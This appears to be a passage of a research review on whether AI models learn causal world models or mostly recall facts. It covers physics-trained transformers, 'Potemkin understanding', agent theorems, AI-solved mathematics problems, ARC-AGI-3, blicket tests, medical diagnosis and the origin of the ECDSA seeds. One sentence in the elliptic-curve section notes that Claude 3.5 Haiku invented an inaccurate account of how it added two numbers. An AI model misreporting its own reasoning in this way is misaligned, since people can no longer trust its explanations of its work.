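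The orbit model also did poorly on a version of the bias test based on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which follows the equation

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the equation that best described the model's predictions. In one sample of solar systems it found that force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense, and it found a different equation in each of the other four samples. When the same program analysed predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

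That comparison was uneven because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could not infer the mass from the orbit. The researchers partly corrected for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the orbits, and again got a nonsensical law. This makes the result fairly solid for this type of model.

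*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the original design. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn from data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly (an R² of 0.86), and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity.

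Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When the model was given 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the orbit from its activations almost perfectly (0.998), but forces less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, they recovered forces better (0.999) than the orbit's shape (about 0.9). With a short time step, two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but not enough to trace an ellipse.

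The model that saw 100 positions and relied on the orbit's shape made more accurate predictions than the model limited to two. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour a description of the pattern over the law that produces it. The researchers chose the two-position limit because they knew the form of Newton's law, but a scientist studying an unknown system would not know the law in advance. They also did not alter the force representation to check whether the model used it.

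These networks were trained only on coordinates, whereas the training data of large language models includes physics textbooks. Vafa's team ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using five solar systems. The models received a planet's position at 450 times, along with a number for ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining numbers. They were not told that the numbers were forces. Within one system, force times distance squared is constant, so anyone who recognised the pattern could calculate the rest from a single value. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law of gravitation if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

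### Potemkin understanding

In language, too, a model can state a concept correctly and fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this gap after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, passing the same exam does not show that they understand.

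The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly identified the word as non-rhyming. The table gives the error rates.

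| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice as high, at 55% overall, because the researchers doubled them so that random guessing would score 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. Doubling is a reasonable way to compare a model with chance, but a reader could easily mistake 55% for the share of wrong answers. The doubling does not affect the rates for writing and editing.

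The post also points out that many people can recite a definition without being able to apply it. This objection is more serious, because the argument assumes that a correct definition shows understanding in a person. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, but they did not give the tasks to a comparison group. They did test an exam that added several classification questions to the definition, and it predicted later success only slightly better. Some errors may also have causes other than a lack of understanding. A model that reads tokens can miscount syllables while understanding what a haiku is, and experts might disagree about which Reddit posts show a psychological bias.

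In a second experiment, models wrote and answered questions related to ones they had already got right. They then graded these answers, along with others they had made wrong on purpose. The grades were inconsistent 31% of the time, which the researchers doubled to give a failure rate of 62%. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its answer wrong. The researchers call the rate a lower bound because a model may also fail to notice its mistakes. But an inconsistent grade shows only that the model made an error somewhere in the process, not always that it misunderstood the concept.

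Both experiments used only models from early 2025 or before, and there appears to be no published replication on the leading models of 2026. The results show that a correct definition was weak evidence of understanding in those models, but the rates may be very different now.

### When good decisions require a causal model

The experiments so far show that systems can predict well without an accurate model of the world. But Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes good enough decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. If regret stays low across those changes, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model, and the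 reconstruction can be more accurate when regret is lower. The proof applies whatever the agent's design or training.

The earlier barometer example shows how choices can reveal a causal model. Suppose a stallholder can cover a stall for £1, and a storm would do £2 of damage to an uncovered one. Covering the stall is worthwhile if the chance of a storm is above 0.5. After an ordinary low reading the chance is 0.8, so the stallholder should cover it. If a child has forced the needle to "low", the chance is 0.31, and covering the stall costs more than it saves on average.

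Now suppose that a child forces the needle on a known fraction q of days, and the stallholder sees a low reading without knowing whether it is genuine. The chance of a storm is

(0.24 + 0.07q) / (0.3 + 0.7q)

which falls to 0.5 when q is about 0.32. A stallholder who makes the best choice at every q will stop covering the stall at that point. An observer can therefore learn from the change in behaviour how strongly the stallholder takes readings to indicate storms, and that forcing the needle does not cause them. With enough such changes, the observer can reconstruct the relevant causes and probabilities.

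The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The changes must cover all the variables that matter to the reward, including mixtures of changes like the one above.
- The agent must have information about each change, so that it can adapt.
- The best decision must depend on the conditions. If covering the stall were always best, the stallholder could do so without knowing anything about the weather.
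- In the basic version, the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward. Covering a stall does not affect the weather.

Ordinary benchmarks don't meet these conditions. Their questions usually come from one source with stable patterns, and a shortcut can work as long as those patterns hold. A high average can also hide complete failure under one kind of change, such as the detours in the taxi experiment. Even a perfect score on CLadder would not show low regret across all the changes the theorem requires.

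The theorem also does not specify how an agent stores its causal model. Thousands of separate rules would count if they produced good decisions under all the changes, since an observer could reconstruct the same model from them.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the result to agents that pursue goals over many steps. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of such goals, an observer can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The agent does not have to be perfect, but the proof assumes it can see the full state of an environment whose rules stay fixed. An agent that considers only the immediate result of each action need not have learned these probabilities, even if it always acts optimally. A benchmark of separate questions is closer to this kind of task, because no answer affects later questions.

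### Learning to experiment from text

These theorems describe what an agent must have learned, but don't establish whether it could learn this from text. Lampinen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system that only reads can still learn how to experiment. For example, someone who reads many laboratory notebooks may learn to change one thing at a time and watch what happens. They can then use this method to find out how a new device works, even though none of the notebooks mentioned it.

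Researchers trained agents to imitate records of an expert who experimented on a system and then used what the experiments revealed. The agents could not act during training, but when they could later intervene, they were able to discover and use causal links that had never appeared in the records. Explanations in words helped agents learn the right strategy even when two features always occurred together in training, so that agents could not tell from the records alone which one mattered. Language models could also apply experimental strategies to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations.

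This weakens the causal parrots argument, since web text includes many descriptions of experiments. But a model can only use the method if it can carry out experiments, for example by running code or operating equipment. When it answers a single question, it has to rely on what it has learned and what the user provides. The researchers used simplified environments, and they expect actively trained agents to develop more reliable strategies.

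### Between local rules and a full world model

Most of the networks in these experiments fall between a collection of local rules and a complete model of their world. A 2024 forum post by jylin04 and colleagues described even the Othello network, the clearest positive case, as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each work in some positions. This description is compatible with Li's results, because narrow rules can together produce a mostly accurate representation of the board, which the network then uses to choose moves.

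Beckmann and colleagues propose asking separately what a network represents and how reliably it uses those representations, instead of asking whether it has a world model. These abilities can develop at different times. In one taxi model, the representations of legal turns and of the destination's direction matured before the model could reliably identify its position. The abilities can also vary independently between models. A smaller model had an internal map about as accurate as the large one's, but it navigated better because it lost track of its position a third as often.

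The same distinction is useful for testing language models. Suppose a model predicts that aspirin's effect will last ten days in the patient who replaces all his platelets in three. The model may lack the information that the effect fades as new platelets replace old ones, or it may have this information but fail to apply it. An examiner can add the information to the question and ask again. If the model then answers "three days", it probably lacked the information or could not recall it. If it still answers "ten", supplying more facts about aspirin is unlikely to help.

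## What new environments and discoveries show beyond recall

One way to rule out recall is to ask a model a question that nobody has yet answered. Until recently, models rarely answered such questions correctly, so they seemed able to do little with what they had memorised.

### The argument from missing discoveries

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that models had memorised practically all of human knowledge and yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". A moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for instance, that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a possible cure. If models never notice such things, they seem able to recite facts when asked but not to put them together.

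Amodei agreed that models had made no big discoveries and attributed this mainly to their level of skill, which would rise with scale. They already drew the kind of connections an ordinary person would, and could write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy. Amodei couldn't really explain why their wider knowledge didn't already give them an advantage. Biology seemed promising because discoveries there depend on knowing many things, and Amodei thought models were "just on the cusp" of combining what they knew.

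In 2023 the evidence fitted both views. If models lacked skill, they would make discoveries as they improved, whereas if their knowledge was inert, larger models would only have more facts to recite. Research on recall has since suggested another reason why models have not made discoveries. A model has to retrieve two facts before it can combine them, and leading models fail to recall many of the facts they have encoded when they answer without thinking first. A model is also unlikely to recall one fact while considering another if no text has ever linked the two.

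### Open problems in mathematics

The discoveries came first in mathematics, where some early successes were hard to tell from recall. Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved", but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. A model that "solved" a problem on the list might therefore have found an old proof.

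That explanation does not work for the unit distance problem, which an internal OpenAI model settled in May 2026. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane.

A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n pairs, since each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair contains two points. A finer grid does better. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, a point five steps away along a row is one unit away, and so is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point now has 12 partners, which gives about 6n pairs. Other spacings give even more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids. More exactly, for any fixed δ above zero, the largest possible number of pairs should stay below

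n^(1 + δ)

once n is large enough. The model proved that this is false. For some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

No text contained this answer, and the best-known statement on the subject was a conjecture to the contrary. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest successes in mathematics so far. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results like this one an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research.

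On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. Some of these results contain the sort of connection that Patel had asked for. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of geometric space, with an object that is easier to handle. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on the curvature of spaces, and then found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model presumably learned the trick from papers like Sauer's and recalled it, but seeing that it would work on those two problems was new.

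*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. A computer proof checker has verified complete proofs for 42% of the results, and OpenAI has withdrawn three results. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, too little to run the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026) credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that human mathematicians have yet to absorb.

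*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August, AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

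The counts don't suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a program can try many candidates and needs only one to work. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of the 372.

These results test inference and refute the claim that language models only recall, but they do not test causal inference. A proof works out what follows from stated assumptions, which doesn't require discovering causes from evidence or predicting the effect of an intervention. In the barometer example, the model would be given the equations and would only have to do the calculation. Failures also matter unusually little in mathematics. A model that solves fewer than one in ten of the problems it attempts is still extremely useful if a proof checker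 can discard the failures.

### What Patel now thinks

By November 2026, Patel, the best-known proponent of the argument from missing discoveries, no longer held it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls putting the question to Amodei and writes that models now make such connections in mathematics on a huge scale. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects models to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

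Patel concedes that models have progressed more on problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that models solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, without that ability. Lacking it may matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies care more about methods that work than about new theory.

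The forecast goes well beyond the mathematical evidence, since it depends on whether success at well-defined problems carries over to less well-defined ones. Patel also keeps part of the older criticism, holding in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive at work as a result. A new employee learns how an office works by trying things and seeing what happens, which is a different skill from proving theorems.

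### Learning an unknown game by playing it

The benchmark described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests a simple form of this skill with games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers avoided making them resemble existing games. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

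Suppose a gap in a wall opens while a block sits on a red square. The block might have opened it, or the gap might open every tenth move regardless. A player can find out which by moving the block away and waiting. The games test intervention as well as inference, because the player has to choose actions that reveal the rules.

The score depends on how many moves this takes. For a completed level it is

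level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of moves the model made and h is a human baseline, the number made by a roughly median player among those who finished the level on a first attempt. A model that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline scores 1%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and no game's total can exceed 100%.

The November figures below come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in two posts that month.

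| Model | Date | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | Standard | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Astra's score of 70.3% depends on both how many levels it finished and how efficiently it played, so it is not the share of games that Astra won. A model could get about that score by finishing every level with 19% more moves than the baseline, or by playing very efficiently but leaving some late levels unfinished. The scores from March are easier to interpret. Official runs stop a model after about five times the human number of moves, and a level finished just before that limit still scores roughly 4%, so a total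 of 0.5% means that the model left most levels unfinished.

The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. Many players did not, so a typical person would score well below 100%.

The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the software around a model can matter. On the standard setup, the model gets a three-line explanation of how to reply, receives no tools from the testers and can carry forward only its own replies. In an earlier experiment, researchers wrote additional software, called harnesses, with three of the public games in mind. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the model still scored 0% on a third game. The first result shows that the model could already read the grid and choose good moves when software organised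 its play. The second shows that a harness that helps with one kind of game can be useless for another.

Astra's 100% is good evidence that a current model, with suitable software, can learn unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as capable human beginners. The 70.3% is better for comparing it with other models and for judging what it does without that software. This difference may not last, because developers tend to build successful ideas from such software into later models. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that tries to discover a game's rules by writing a program, and *VISTA* (2026) adds visual software to general-purpose models. Both used the 25 public games, which the Foundation excludes from its official scores because they are easier and anyone can design software around them.

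Recall could still contribute to high official scores. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not given the code, so it had evidently trained on similar puzzles. A developer could also train a model on thousands of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. Such training would be less useful because the official games are unpublished and deliberately differ from the public ones, and the model would still have to find out which rules apply in each game. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than the other tests here to the conditions in the theorems on agents, but its few dozen small games fall far short of the full range of changes those theorems require.

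### Which objects switch on the machine

Psychologists have long used a simpler test of causal learning. An experimenter shows a child a machine that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it, and the child has to work out which objects are blickets. The name is invented and the objects are arbitrary, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

The rule may be that any single blicket turns on the machine's light, or that it takes two together. Suppose object A alone does nothing, but A and B together turn on the light. Then only B is a blicket under the "any" rule, while both are blickets under the "both" rule. A good experimenter would next test B alone rather than repeat A, because B alone would turn on the light only under the "any" rule. With four objects and two possible rules, there are already 2 × 2⁴ = 32 combinations to consider.

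In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version in which they could choose which objects to test. The models reliably worked out "any" rules but often failed on "both" rules, even when the evidence for "both" rules was as strong or stronger. This happened across model families, sizes and prompt styles, and performance fell as the number of objects grew.

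Adults have the same bias. In 2014, Christopher Lucas and colleagues found that young children accept a "both" rule more readily than adults when the evidence supports it. GX-Chen's team compared the models' conclusions with those of both groups and found that they resembled the adults'. The models may have learned the adults' assumption from text, which mostly describes causes that act alone.

The errors came partly from how the models approached the problem. Having them list possible explanations and then discard those that the evidence ruled out greatly reduced the bias. The models could therefore use the evidence but tended to settle on the usual kind of explanation too early. These models date from early 2025 or before, when leading models could barely play games like those in ARC-AGI-3, so the bias may have changed greatly since.

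### Diagnosing patients

Doctors also choose what to find out next. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the company's sequential diagnosis study, which *Science* published in October 2026. An AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, starting with little information and having to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease.

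| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study tests recall and inference together. A system can't diagnose a rare disease it doesn't know, so broad recall is a large advantage on the *New England Journal* cases, which a generalist might never see in a career. The emergency cases are more informative about inference, because the physicians should know most of the diseases involved, and the AI still did much better. The AI also had to decide which facts to ask for, whereas an ordinary examination question supplies them all.

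The study provides less evidence about intervention. Ordering a blood test reveals the value of a variable but does not change it, so in Pearl's terms it is observation, like reading the barometer. A model that diagnoses correctly may still fail to predict what a treatment would do to the patient. Simulated patients also give clear answers and stay until the results arrive, which real patients don't always do.

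### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

An internal Claude model recently explained something that had puzzled cryptographers for more than twenty years. Widely used American encryption standards rely on elliptic curves, equations whose constants come from "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from. Some suspected the agency had tried many seeds until it found one that gave a curve it could secretly break.

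An NSA employee recalled that the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying candidate phrases. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Claude found in under half an hour that the seeds came instead from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. This makes a backdoor much less plausible.

The model worked back from a result to the process that produced it, which is much like the first step in answering a counterfactual. Its answer is convincing because anyone can rerun the process. Each seed is a 160-bit number, so even if the model had tried a trillion settings, the chance that a wrong setting would produce a given seed is about 1 in 10³⁶. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. A model can easily invent a plausible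 history for a number, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59, but an invented history would not regenerate the seeds.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model needs to succeed only once to make a discovery, and people hear mostly about the successes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google instead tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the set starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

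This is a test of reliability. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, repeating the questions would not have lowered its score, so most of the failures must have occurred on questions that the model could also get right. A model with a 97% chance of success on each try and independent errors would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. Occasional slips could therefore account for much of the fall in score, without any large gap in the models' knowledge.

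Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped far less with images than with text. Occasional errors matter more in everyday use than in mathematics, because a proof checker can reject a model's failed attempts at a theorem, while someone who asks a chatbot a question once gets only the first reply.
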